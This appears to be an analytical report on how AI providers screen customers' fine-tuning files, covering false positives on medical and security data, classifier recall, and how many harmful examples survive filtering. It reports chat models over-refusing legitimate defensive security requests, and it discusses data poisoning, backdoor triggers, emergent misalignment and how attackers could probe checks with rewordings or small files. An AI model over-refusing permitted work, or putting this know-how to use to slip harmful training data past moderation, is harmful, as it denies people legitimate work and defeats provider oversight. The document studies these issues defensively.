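The table summarises what each provider has disclosed about its service. "Not stated" means the listed sources don't cover the question. "None described" means they don't describe a check, though one may still exist.

| Service | What the provider checks | When | File rule | What the customer learns | Can customers change the thresholds? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
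| OpenAI | Text against its usage policies; images for people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs | Before training | Rejects files with "too many" violations; skips images | For text, two possible grounds; for images, the reasons for skipping | No setting documented | OpenAI, 2023; error message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, wording in use by August 2025 |
| Azure, text | Violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm | Before training, during data import | Job fails if content exceeds a set severity | Categories, and in one case a count | No | Microsoft, 2025; Ayala, February 2025 |
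| Azure, images | People, faces, CAPTCHAs | During data validation | Skips images; job fails above a limit, 200 in one case | Reasons for skipping | Not stated | Microsoft, November 2025; Hassan K, 2025 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic's models | Consistency with Anthropic's usage policies | Not stated | Not stated | That automated tests flagged the job, and to contact support | Not stated | AWS, 2026 |
| Bedrock, Amazon Nova | None described | – | – | – | – | AWS, September 2026; AWS, 2026 |
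| Google, Gemini | None described | – | – | – | – | Google Cloud, July 2026; Google Cloud, June 2026 |

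## Legitimate data that gets blocked: medicine, security and other fields

Some customers need to train on text about injury, attacks or abuse because their models will have to work with it. A crisis line's messages mention suicide, and a security firm's reports explain how malware works. A content check may flag many of these examples even if training on them would do no harm.

No provider publishes error rates for its check on training files. The measured evidence comes from filters on live traffic, public moderation classifiers, and chat models that refuse requests. It shows the kinds of text that moderation tends to misjudge, but not how many training files a provider blocks, because the classifier, the threshold and the rule for rejecting a file may all differ.

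### Why classifiers flag acceptable text

Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reported on Microsoft's forum that Azure's live filter kept blocking phrases like "suicidal thoughts denied" in clinicians' dictated notes. The classifier reacts to the subject of the text rather than its purpose, so the phrase matches a self-harm category even though a psychiatrist would write it to record that the patient has no such thoughts.

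*Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation* (2023) gives the example of a parent asking how to protect a child from bullying at school. GPT-3.5 labelled the question violent on the grounds that bullying is a form of violence, while GPT-4 labelled it harmless on the grounds that the parent wanted to keep the child safe.

A few words can be enough to make a guard model (a model built for moderation) flag harmless text. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents one such model, lists trigger words in harmless contexts as the main pattern among the model's genuine false positives. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the effect with harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attacks on language models. The guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none, so the error isn't inevitable.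 *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard model with 96.7% recall that still flags 9.05% of harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding language, which would mean about 90 false flags in a file of 1,000 such examples.

Often the record doesn't show the customer's purpose. One line of a training file holds a note and the desired answer, but not the hospital's licence or its plans for the model. A staff moderator on Microsoft's forum suggested that Müller add a prefix marking each text as a psychiatric note from an authenticated clinician, but warned that this might not work. Anyone can type such a prefix, so a check that relied on it would be easy to defeat. Some classifiers also can't use the extra information. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave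 moderation systems each other's category definitions and rules, but classifiers like OpenAI's omni-moderation still used their own fixed categories.

Specialist language causes further errors, because words that are routine in one profession mean something else in most of the text a classifier learned from. In *MedAlign* (2023), Azure's filter blocked a phrase from a patient's record, "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue", which describes a baby having trouble breastfeeding. *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found that omni-moderation classed "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

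Quoted abuse is hard for a similar reason. People commenting on a hateful remark usually make it clear that they are quoting, but a training record for an abuse detector contains only the remark and a label. *Safety-Flag* (2026) shows a model flagging a person's harmless description of themselves as unsafe. Relying on obvious words also causes misses. A different model passed a sentence that called for schools to exclude disabled children but contained no slur.

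Some facts are useful for both defence and attack. An explanation of how malware survives a restart, for example, can help a reader remove it or write similar malware. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because two customers could upload identical training examples and differ only in what they do with the model. Whether flagging such an example counts as a false positive depends on the provider's policy.

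### Medicine

Filters rarely block everyday questions. *MultiQ&A* (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo original and reworded questions from general benchmarks and counted how often content filtering prevented an answer. *Better to Ask in English* (2023) made the same count for healthcare questions in four languages.

Other studies used more sensitive text. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* describes sending emergency department notes to GPT-4 on Azure. The *MedAlign* team sent clinicians' questions with patients' records. Balloli and colleagues tested questions about pregnancy, each paired with a video transcript, and Kim and colleagues tested 258 transcripts of counselling sessions.

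| Text | System | Share blocked or flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions and rewordings | Filter on GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 0.1% of 2.26 million | *MultiQ&A* |
| Healthcare questions | Filter on GPT-3.5 | 0–0.5%, depending on language | *Better to Ask in English* |
| Emergency department notes | Azure's live filter | 1.5% (3 of 200) | *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* |
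| Pregnancy questions with video transcripts | omni-moderation | 3.57% | Balloli and colleagues |
| Clinical questions with patients' records | Azure's live filter | 14.5% (44 of 303) | *MedAlign* |
| Counselling transcripts | omni-moderation | 2% | Kim and colleagues |
| Counselling transcripts | Llama Guard 3 | 28% | Kim and colleagues |

None of these systems was checking training data, and some of the samples are small. The pregnancy figure corresponds to two of the 56 questions in that study.

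Moderation filters block medical data mostly in fields such as psychiatry, obstetrics and emergency care, whose normal vocabulary overlaps with that of self-harm, sex or violence. Medical subject matter alone doesn't seem to be the cause. *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance* gives Google's safety ratings for 1,026 medical exam questions, and none was above "low" in any of four categories. In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, Gemini declined two of 120 ophthalmology questions as inappropriate.

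The length of the requests probably contributes to *MedAlign*'s high block rate, since each question came with a patient's record and a single phrase anywhere in it could trigger the filter. One version of the system sent the record in pieces, so if the filter blocked one piece, the system could still answer using information from another.

Some moderation categories cover the content that a legitimate dataset is meant to contain. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags on the counselling transcripts were for "Specialized Advice", a category that treats professional medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Counselling consists largely of such advice. Balloli and colleagues point out that the same category should have caught nearly all the answers in their study, since most contained medical information, yet Llama Guard flagged only 4.2% of them.

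Kim and colleagues also measured how well each system found harmful replies by therapists. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity, and specificity is the share of acceptable texts that a classifier leaves alone. Llama Guard had a recall of 34.3% and a balanced accuracy of 50.9%, so its false positive rate must have been:

$$1 - (2 \times 0.509 - 0.343) \approx 0.33$$

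Llama Guard flagged about a third of the harmful replies and about a third of the acceptable ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart on this material. omni-moderation flagged few acceptable replies, but it found only 9% of the harmful ones.

A study of crisis messages gives some idea of how moderation might treat a hospital's training file. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested classifiers on 900 simulated messages from people in a mental health crisis and 900 ordinary ones on subjects such as appointments, insurance and diet. A guard model from NVIDIA flagged 220 of the ordinary messages. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged one ordinary message and 377 crisis messages (42%). On a second set, written by people, omni-moderation flagged 88% of the crisis messages.

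Nelson and colleagues wanted a tool that detects crises, so 42% was too low for them. But a hospital training a model to recognise crisis messages would need those messages in its training file. If a provider used this classifier on the user messages, the hospital could lose between two fifths and nine tenths of them.

Direct evidence about training data is scarce. In *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a model to identify symptoms and signs of suicide risk, training it on 665 posts from people describing their depression. They chose GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 and other newer models had stricter limits on tuning with text about self-harm. They don't report a rejected file, but their account is consistent with those of the customers who found OpenAI's check stricter for newer models. *Exploring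 the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports* also describes tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Dutch reports on assisted suicide, so the check for GPT-3.5 let through at least some files on suicide. GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably no longer an option, because OpenAI scheduled its tuned versions for shutdown in October 2026.

### Security

In security, the main evidence is about chat models that refuse requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These figures count vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals.

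The refusal rate varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it), 34.3% about malware analysis and 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

Requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The two groups came from sorting real requests by keyword, not from writing matched pairs, so the requests with those words may also have been riskier, although the paper describes the groups as equivalent in meaning. A statistical model that used the meaning of the whole request predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One that used only attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. A security firm might therefore gain little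 by replacing suspicious words in its training file.

The models refused more often when a request mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements about authorisation, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

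These results are most relevant to checks that use a general language model to judge training examples, as OpenAI's did when the company announced it in 2023. Such a model may be similarly prone to flagging attack-related text. The results are less relevant to Azure, whose four published categories don't cover malware. A file about removing malware should pass Azure's check unless the classifier mistakes phrases such as "kill the process" for violence. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how any vendor's data check handles vulnerability reports or defensive code.

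### How far the figures carry over

A moderation filter with a low error rate in live use can still block a legitimate training file. In the emergency department study, false flags blocked three of 200 notes, which the team left out of its analysis. At the same rate, a clean training file of 1,000 notes would get about 15 false flags. If the errors were independent, the file would have an 88% chance of being rejected under the rule that rejects any file with more than ten flags.

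An error rate measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another, even with the same classifier. *Legilimens* (2024) reports that OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 55.3% of the harmless texts in one collection and missed under 1% of the harmful ones. In another collection, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless texts and missed 62% of the harmful ones.

Different filters also give different results for the same text. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tested several models on puzzles hidden in stories, with 600 attempts per model. Content filtering blocked 585 of the attempts with Claude Fable 5.1 and 206 with Claude Fable 5, but none with GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1 on the few puzzles that reached it. A customer's file that fails on one service may therefore pass on another, or for another model on the same service.

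### What rejected customers report

Customers' accounts do concern training data, but they are anecdotes, mostly about files that outsiders can't inspect.

A healthcare developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization* was tuning a model on scientific papers. OpenAI flagged several lines, including some that contained names or Google search results, although its public Moderation API flagged none of them. Another customer in the thread had the same problem with lines that mentioned celebrities. If names caused the flags, the medical subject may have been irrelevant.

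The researcher of political speech in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* has a stronger case. After OpenAI refused the first file, its support team encouraged the researcher to try again. The researcher then submitted data from SemEval 2018, a public benchmark that researchers already use for identifying which side of an issue a tweet supports, and got the same error. The dataset contains offensive language as well as political content, so the refusal doesn't show which of the two OpenAI objected to.

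On Azure, Ayala's file for a classifier failed with 70 flags for violence. Cohen's file, which also failed for violence, included dialogue from films and television. A single line of dialogue doesn't show that a threat in it is fictional.

The error rates for images reported in wguo6358's thread range from about 0.5% to almost 80%, but neither figure is reliable. The images behind the highest rate turned out to contain faces, which are banned, and the customer with the lowest rate noted that OpenAI's logs didn't distinguish banned images from ones the service had failed to download. The ban on faces also stops some harmless projects. One participant asked how to build a model that tells happy faces from sad ones, and others replied that OpenAI doesn't appear to allow it.

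### What deleting the flagged examples does

The usual advice to a rejected customer is to remove the flagged examples and try again. For a dataset about abuse, this changes what the model learns. Let $\pi$ be the share of abusive posts in the file, $r$ the share of those that the check flags, and $f$ its false positive rate on the other posts. After the customer deletes everything flagged, the share of abusive posts is:

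$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and that the check flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. Removing the flagged posts leaves about 753, of which 60 are abusive, so the abusive share falls from 30% to 8%. A detector trained on the remaining posts would learn that abuse is rare and would be less likely to flag it.

The customer could restore the balance by repeating the remaining 60 abusive posts, but this would not restore the range of abuse. Those posts passed the check because they contained nothing obviously abusive. The detector would be trained on veiled insults and hardly any open threats, so it might miss the most dangerous posts.

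*HateModerate* (2023) supports this with the opposite experiment, adding examples matched to a content policy to a hate speech detector's training data. The detector then made fewer mistakes on the paper's own test and on the independent HateCheck test, and did about as well as before on three older tests. It also made fewer mistakes than OpenAI's API on the paper's own test. Abuse datasets can't easily spare their worst examples, because some are already missing. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* covers 63 datasets and reports that most of them come from public sources where moderators had already removed most of the illegal content.

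Deletion also makes research results hard to compare. The political researcher objected that a model tuned on a reduced file could not be compared with earlier ones. Live filters have caused the same problem. The *MedAlign* team had to recalculate its human ratings for the 259 questions that the filter had let through. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of how well models predict people's emotional reactions to pictures, filters blocked sexually explicit images and, for Gemini, gore. The researchers compared all the models again without those images, which made the comparison fair but left out some of the pictures likely to provoke the strongest reactions.

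### Why providers are strict

Providers have reason to treat a missed attack as worse than a blocked project, because a small amount of harmful data can damage a model. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report had used to show how safety training prevents harmful answers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to these prompts, including biased content and disinformation.

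The provider also can't verify the data's purpose from the file. Microsoft's staff moderator told Müller that the self-harm filter is deliberately conservative because the model can't distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* acknowledges the same limitation in safety mechanisms generally, and cites threat analysts and crisis care providers as examples of affected customers.

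A classifier with few false alarms may miss more of what it should flag, as omni-moderation did with the crisis messages. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, four dedicated guard models all had fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. But the guard models could miss more harmful content on subjects they were not built for.

These arguments justify a strict default, but they don't justify refusing all exceptions. A provider can learn who a customer is from contracts, professional licences and past use, which are much harder to fake than a sentence in a training file.

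### Exemptions and appeals

OpenAI's version of this is the trust tier for reviewed partners that Will Hang mentioned in 2024. He wrote in wguo6358's thread that the company considers partners of any size and that paying more isn't enough to get in. Customers who want to tune on pictures of people need a high enough tier. Hang didn't explain how to apply or what the company looks for. The political researcher asked OpenAI to exempt the dataset and had received no acknowledgement after almost three weeks. Another customer in that thread wrote to the researcher access and safety teams and was still waiting after a month. A new exemption would be of little use now because OpenAI accepts no new self-serve jobs after 15 December 2026.

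Microsoft offers exemptions for live use, and they sometimes work. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that Azure's default filter blocked prompts with violent language until the team deployed a custom configuration. Müller, however, had requested an exception for self-harm and seen no change. The staff moderator told him that Microsoft generally expects safeguards such as verified clinician logins, audit logs, documented patient consent and a signed agreement on health data. A large hospital may already have all of these, but a small developer probably doesn't.

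*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that its university team obtained permission for modified abuse monitoring on Azure, which stops the provider's staff from reading the team's prompts and answers. This protects patients' privacy but doesn't change what a classifier flags. It also wouldn't help with the check on training data, where Microsoft's thresholds are fixed.

Amazon moderates its own models more flexibly. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announces that customers with approved business uses can adjust moderation in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Controls that protect children and privacy stay on for everyone. The settings cover Nova Lite and Nova Pro in one US region. They apply to processing and generating content, and the announcement doesn't mention training data. The same arrangement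 would work well for checking training data. A crisis line could get a higher limit for self-harm but not for hate, and no customer could switch off the check for child abuse.

Exemptions carry risks because a reviewed customer may later upload something different, or an attacker may take over its account. Reviewers also don't always agree. In *DistressBench* (2026), three clinicians judged whether chatbots' replies to people in distress were free of harmful instructions, and any two of them agreed about 84% of the time. A provider can limit these risks by approving a named project, checking its files against the project's description, and still testing the finished model.

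### Telling customers which lines failed

Many rejected customers ask only for the numbers of the flagged lines. OpenAI seems to have supplied these for text at one time, since the healthcare developer knew which lines OpenAI had flagged. Without them, a customer has to search by uploading parts of the file. If the service rejects a file for any flag, and a 1,000-line file has one flagged line, the customer can find it in about ten uploads by repeatedly halving the file.

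The search becomes much longer when there are many flags. Each upload gives a yes or a no, so finding $d$ flagged lines among $n$ takes on average at least about this many uploads:

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{d}$$

For 70 flagged lines in 1,000, that is about 360. Vague messages are therefore hardest on honest customers in specialist fields, because their files get the most false flags.

Line numbers would also help attackers. They could put 1,000 rewordings of one harmful example into a file and learn from a single upload which of them pass. With only a verdict on the whole file, they would need many more uploads. Vague messages slow attackers down but don't stop them, because they need only a few harmful examples that pass and can test those in small files. An honest customer, by contrast, has to find every flagged line.

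A provider could give the line numbers of blocked examples only to customers it has reviewed, and a general reason to everyone else. It could also limit the number of failed jobs per account, which would make it harder to use the check to test rewordings. Either measure would help honest customers more than a vague message would, and reveal less to attackers than a full list of blocked lines.

Line numbers help a customer whose flagged examples are stray mistakes. They would not have helped Ayala, who needed the flagged lines for her classifier, or a hospital whose whole file is about self-harm. Such customers need an exemption or a model they can train themselves. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* describes how a team working with an NHS trust in Oxford put together 1,352 psychiatric notes chosen to be rich in self-harm, and analysed such records with a model running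 entirely on the health service's own computers. The team did this to protect patient privacy, but running a model this way also means that no provider can block the data.

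## How much openly harmful data is caught, and how much is enough to matter

Blocking some legitimate files is easier to justify if the check also stops harmful ones. It should work best on openly harmful examples, such as a request for help with a burglary followed by an answer that gives it, because a classifier needs no information beyond the example itself. An attacker may fill a file with such examples, but an honest customer's chat logs can also contain them by accident.

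### Files made mostly of harmful examples

When nearly every example in a file is harmful, even a classifier that misses most of them can flag enough to get the file rejected. OpenAI's public Moderation API flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues gave it, but 21 flags would still have been enough to reject the file under a rule that allows at most ten.

The same rule could never stop a file of ten examples. Rejecting a small file if any example is flagged would, at 21% recall, stop a file of ten harmful examples about 91% of the time ($1 - 0.79^{10}$), while blocking few clean files of that size. So providers have good reason to be stricter with small files.

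There is little direct evidence from real services, and most of it comes from 2024. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI refused to fine-tune GPT-4o on a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples, but doesn't specify whether the data check or the test of the finished model led to the refusal.

They also uploaded files of 5,000 examples in which 25 to 100 were answers to harmful requests and the rest were passages from books. The data check passed all of these files for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI blocked the models only after training. In 30 jobs on these two models, including some with political commentary or insecure code, the data check stopped one file. It contained 100 answers hostile to Joe Biden, and the check stopped it for GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o.

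The file with 100 harmful answers gives a rough idea of how strict the check was. If OpenAI's limit was ten flags, the classifier must have missed at least 90 of the 100. If the classifier found most of them, the limit must have been far higher than ten. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI keeps the limit loose to avoid false positives.

The test of the finished model blocked every GPT-4o model trained on the harmful answers, but it was inconsistent in two GPT-4o jobs that used only book passages, passing one model and blocking the other. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team saw no sign of a data check. This conflicts with OpenAI's 2023 announcement but fits what happened to Qi's files.

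### How many harmful examples classifiers find

Research on defences gives better figures for recall, although it tests public classifiers instead of the vendors' own checks. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) ran five moderation methods on the questions from 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. GPT-4o removed 1,108 of the pairs, a recall of 74%, and the other 392 went into training. Llama Guard 2, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's Moderation API all did worse. A mild question can have a harmful answer, so a check that scores the whole exchange might find more.

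Results vary a good deal between datasets. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured F1 scores of 64% for Llama Guard 3 and 68% for OpenAI's Moderation API on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. On JailbreakBench, the scores were 89% and 75%.

A provider can get much higher recall by training a classifier on the kind of data it expects. The same team built a classifier that found at least 99.9% of the harmful prompts in its test files, and trained a version of Llama Guard 3 to similar accuracy. The training and test prompts came from different parts of the same collection, which made the harmful prompts easier to detect. The team's own classifier wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, compared with under 5% in three sets of narrower tasks such as school maths.

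*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. Llama Guard 3 averaged 30% recall across 24 benchmarks, and it caught only 5% of 105 harmful requests that a chat model had answered. Further training raised that 5% to 90%, but the guard then flagged 30% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 1.6%. A refined version flagged 13% with the same recall. Higher recall could therefore mean more false flags for medical and security customers, who already get the most.

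The paper's title suggests one reason why missed examples might do less damage than the caught ones would have done. If the model would have answered a request anyway, training on the answer probably changes the model less than training on an answer it would have refused to give. This is a guess, because the paper tested a guard on requests, not on training files.

### What remains after filtering

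If a file contains $m$ harmful examples and the provider drops everything that a classifier with recall $r$ flags, the expected number left is:

$$(1 - r)\,m$$

With 100 harmful examples and 95% recall, five remain. At GPT-4o's 74%, 26 remain, and at the Moderation API's 21%, 79 remain.

Whether this matters depends on how a model's behaviour changes with the dose. Ham and colleagues provide the most useful figures. They gave Llama3-8B 10,000 examples of safety training, then tuned it on maths problems mixed with harmful pairs from BeaverTails. They measured the share of 1,000 answers to other harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmful, with and without their specially trained Llama Guard 3 as a filter:

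| Harmful examples | File size | Harmful share | Harmful answers, no filter | Harmful answers, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 16.2% | 1.9–3.4% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 10% | 38.7% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 55.7% | 2.4% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 63.2% | 4.4% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 57.3% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 71.3% | 1.5% |

With a very accurate filter, dropping harmful examples kept the model almost as safe as one trained on a clean file. It didn't hurt performance on the customer's task either. With 100 harmful examples in the file, accuracy on maths problems was 42.5% with the filter and 39.9% without it. This is the best case for per-example moderation, and it suits an honest customer whose logs contain some abuse. If 20 of 5,000 support conversations are abusive, a classifier with 74% recall misses about five of them.

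In one test, however, filtering made the model less safe. When the harmless part of the file was AlpacaEval instead of maths, the model gave harmful answers 23.7% of the time without the filter and 46.5% with it. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instructions can weaken refusals by themselves, which may explain why the filtered model was unsafe, but not why it was worse than the unfiltered one.

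### Do five examples matter?

In a large file, five openly harmful examples probably have little effect. In the table, the first 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. If the effect were proportional, five would add less than one point. The next 50, in a somewhat larger file, added another 22 points, which suggests that the first few add even less than this estimate.

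The evidence at very low doses is indirect, though. Qi and colleagues did not test fewer than ten harmful examples, and Bowen and colleagues did not test any number between zero and 25. Both teams trained for five passes, so the models saw each harmful example five times. In Qi's smallest attack, the ten harmful examples made up the whole file. When 25 of Bowen's 5,000 examples were harmful, GPT-4o failed OpenAI's test after training. This is only weak evidence that 25 are enough, since the test also blocked a model trained only on book passages.

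For 25 harmful examples to get past moderation, a file has to contain about 500 of them if recall is 95%, but fewer than 100 if recall is 74%.

The dose that matters also depends on the model:

- **Earlier safety training.** When Ham and colleagues used only 1,000 safety examples instead of 10,000, a file with 100 harmful examples led to 48.1% harmful answers instead of 16.2%.
- **Earlier harmful training.** *DANGERLENS* (2026) tuned a small model of 0.5 billion parameters on 200, 400 and 600 harmful examples, and it complied with 19%, 27% and 25% of harmful requests. Models that had been exposed to harmful data before reached 25%, 32% and 32%.
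- **Size.** Bowen and colleagues tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on files with up to 2% harmful examples, and larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same data. If their regression uses natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 2 was an exception, with its larger versions apparently less affected.

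How harmful an example looks is a poor guide to how much damage it does. In *GradShield* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 16% of harmful requests after unfiltered training that included one openly harmful dataset, and with 75% after training that instead included a less obviously harmful one. Content filters such as Llama Guard were also less effective on the less obvious kind of data.

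### Number and share

A provider setting a limit on harmful examples needs to know whether damage depends on their number or their share of the file. Most experiments can't separate the two because they keep the file size fixed.

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) by tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong (1,500 examples), or once 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). The team warns that 25% is not a lower bound, since other work has altered models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

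The researchers also measured a pattern of activity inside the model that they call the "toxic persona", which is strongest on quotes from morally questionable characters. This activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the training file was bad, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. The share of bad data at which misbehaviour appears therefore depends partly on how sensitive the test is.

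Newer work supports this. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. On standard questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, even when 90% of the file was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rates were much higher:

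| Insecure code in the file | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of harmful examples from 90% to 20% made almost no difference to GPT-4o's misalignment, and some was still visible at 5%. In another experiment, models tuned on files in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, with the highest rate for any question being 8.7%. A few harmful examples left in a file might also affect only requests that resemble them, and a provider's general safety test could miss this. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test shares as low as the five in 5,000 that a good filter might leave.

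The clearest evidence that the number of harmful examples matters more than their proportion comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the request contained a secret trigger phrase, mixing the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The researchers got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

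The trigger limits how far this result applies. A trigger lets a model learn the harmful behaviour separately from everything else, so clean examples never contradict it. Openly harmful data has no trigger, but a customer's maths problems don't contradict it either, because they don't show the model refusing a harmful request. The table from Ham and colleagues fits this explanation. When harmful examples stayed at 10% of the file, harmful answers rose from 16% to 63% as the file grew. 250 harmful examples among 2,250 clean ones also did slightly more damage than 300 among 700. Larger files also mean longer training, so these results don't prove that the number of harmful examples alone matters, but they show that a low share gives little protection.

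Examples of refusals seem to counteract harmful data much better than harmless data in general does. Ham and colleagues tested 1,000 safety examples against a customer's file containing 100 harmful ones. When they trained the model on the safety examples first and the file afterwards, 48.1% of its answers were harmful. When they mixed the same number of safety examples into the file and trained a model with no prior safety training, 2.0% were. Wang's results are consistent with this, since their correct code directly contradicted the insecure code, and it took a large share of insecure code to cause visible misalignment.

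A provider could therefore add its own refusals to every customer's training run to offset some of the harmful examples that its classifier misses. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment caused by insecure code. The provider would still need to test the model afterwards, because Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return when prompts contained code-like cues, even after training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat.

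### Dropping examples and rejecting files

If the number of harmful examples matters most, the two file rules protect quite differently. Dropping flagged examples removes a fixed proportion $r$ of the harmful ones, so the number left grows with the number uploaded. Rejecting files with too many flags roughly caps the number that gets through. If the limit is $k$ flags, a file reaches it at about $k/r$ harmful examples, and a file with many more is very likely to be rejected.

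For a limit of ten flags, and ignoring false positives, the rules compare like this:

| Harmful examples that reach training | 95% recall | 74% recall | 21% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop flagged examples, 100 uploaded | 5 | 26 | 79 |
| Drop flagged examples, 1,000 uploaded | 50 | 260 | 790 |
| Reject files with more than ten flags | up to about 11 | up to about 14 | up to about 48 |
| Reject those files and drop flagged examples from the rest | under 1 | about 4 | about 38 |

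Dropping flagged examples works well when an honest file contains a few stray harmful ones, so that $m$ is small. It works badly against someone who uploads harmful data in bulk, which rejecting whole files handles. Using both rules is much better than using either alone if the classifier's recall is good. At 21% recall, the combination still lets through more harmful examples than Qi and colleagues needed.

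The ceiling also depends on the classifier missing examples at random, which it probably doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 95% of examples for 28% of the kinds of harm and 5% for the rest, for an average recall of about 30%. If a file contained 100 harmful examples of mixed kinds, the classifier would flag about 30 and the service would reject the file. If all 100 were of a kind it catches only 5% of the time, it would flag about five, with only a 1% chance of flagging more than ten. A provider therefore needs to measure recall for each kind of harm, because it can't estimate its protection from the average alone.

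A fixed limit on flagged examples blocks too many large, clean files, so a limit set as a share of the file is fairer to honest customers. But a 1% limit allows 1,000 flags in a file of 100,000 examples. At 74% recall, about 350 harmful examples could remain after the service drops everything it flagged. Souly's results suggest that the clean data in such a file would do little to dilute their effect. One compromise is to keep the fixed limit but send large files that exceed it to a reviewer instead of rejecting them automatically.

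## Harm that no single example shows

Every file rule, whether it counts flags or adds up scores, relies on the classifier finding something wrong with individual examples. But the model learns from all the examples together, so a file can pass with no flags and still produce a harmful model.

### The limit in principle

Let $A$ be the set of all training examples that a check accepts. The check judges each example without regard to the rest, so it also accepts every file that consists only of examples from $A$, in any number and combination. It protects a model with weights $\theta$ only if this condition holds:

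$$\text{for every file } D \text{ of examples from } A,\ \text{training } \theta \text{ on } D \text{ gives a safe model}$$

A better classifier makes $A$ smaller, but the condition still covers every combination of the examples that remain.

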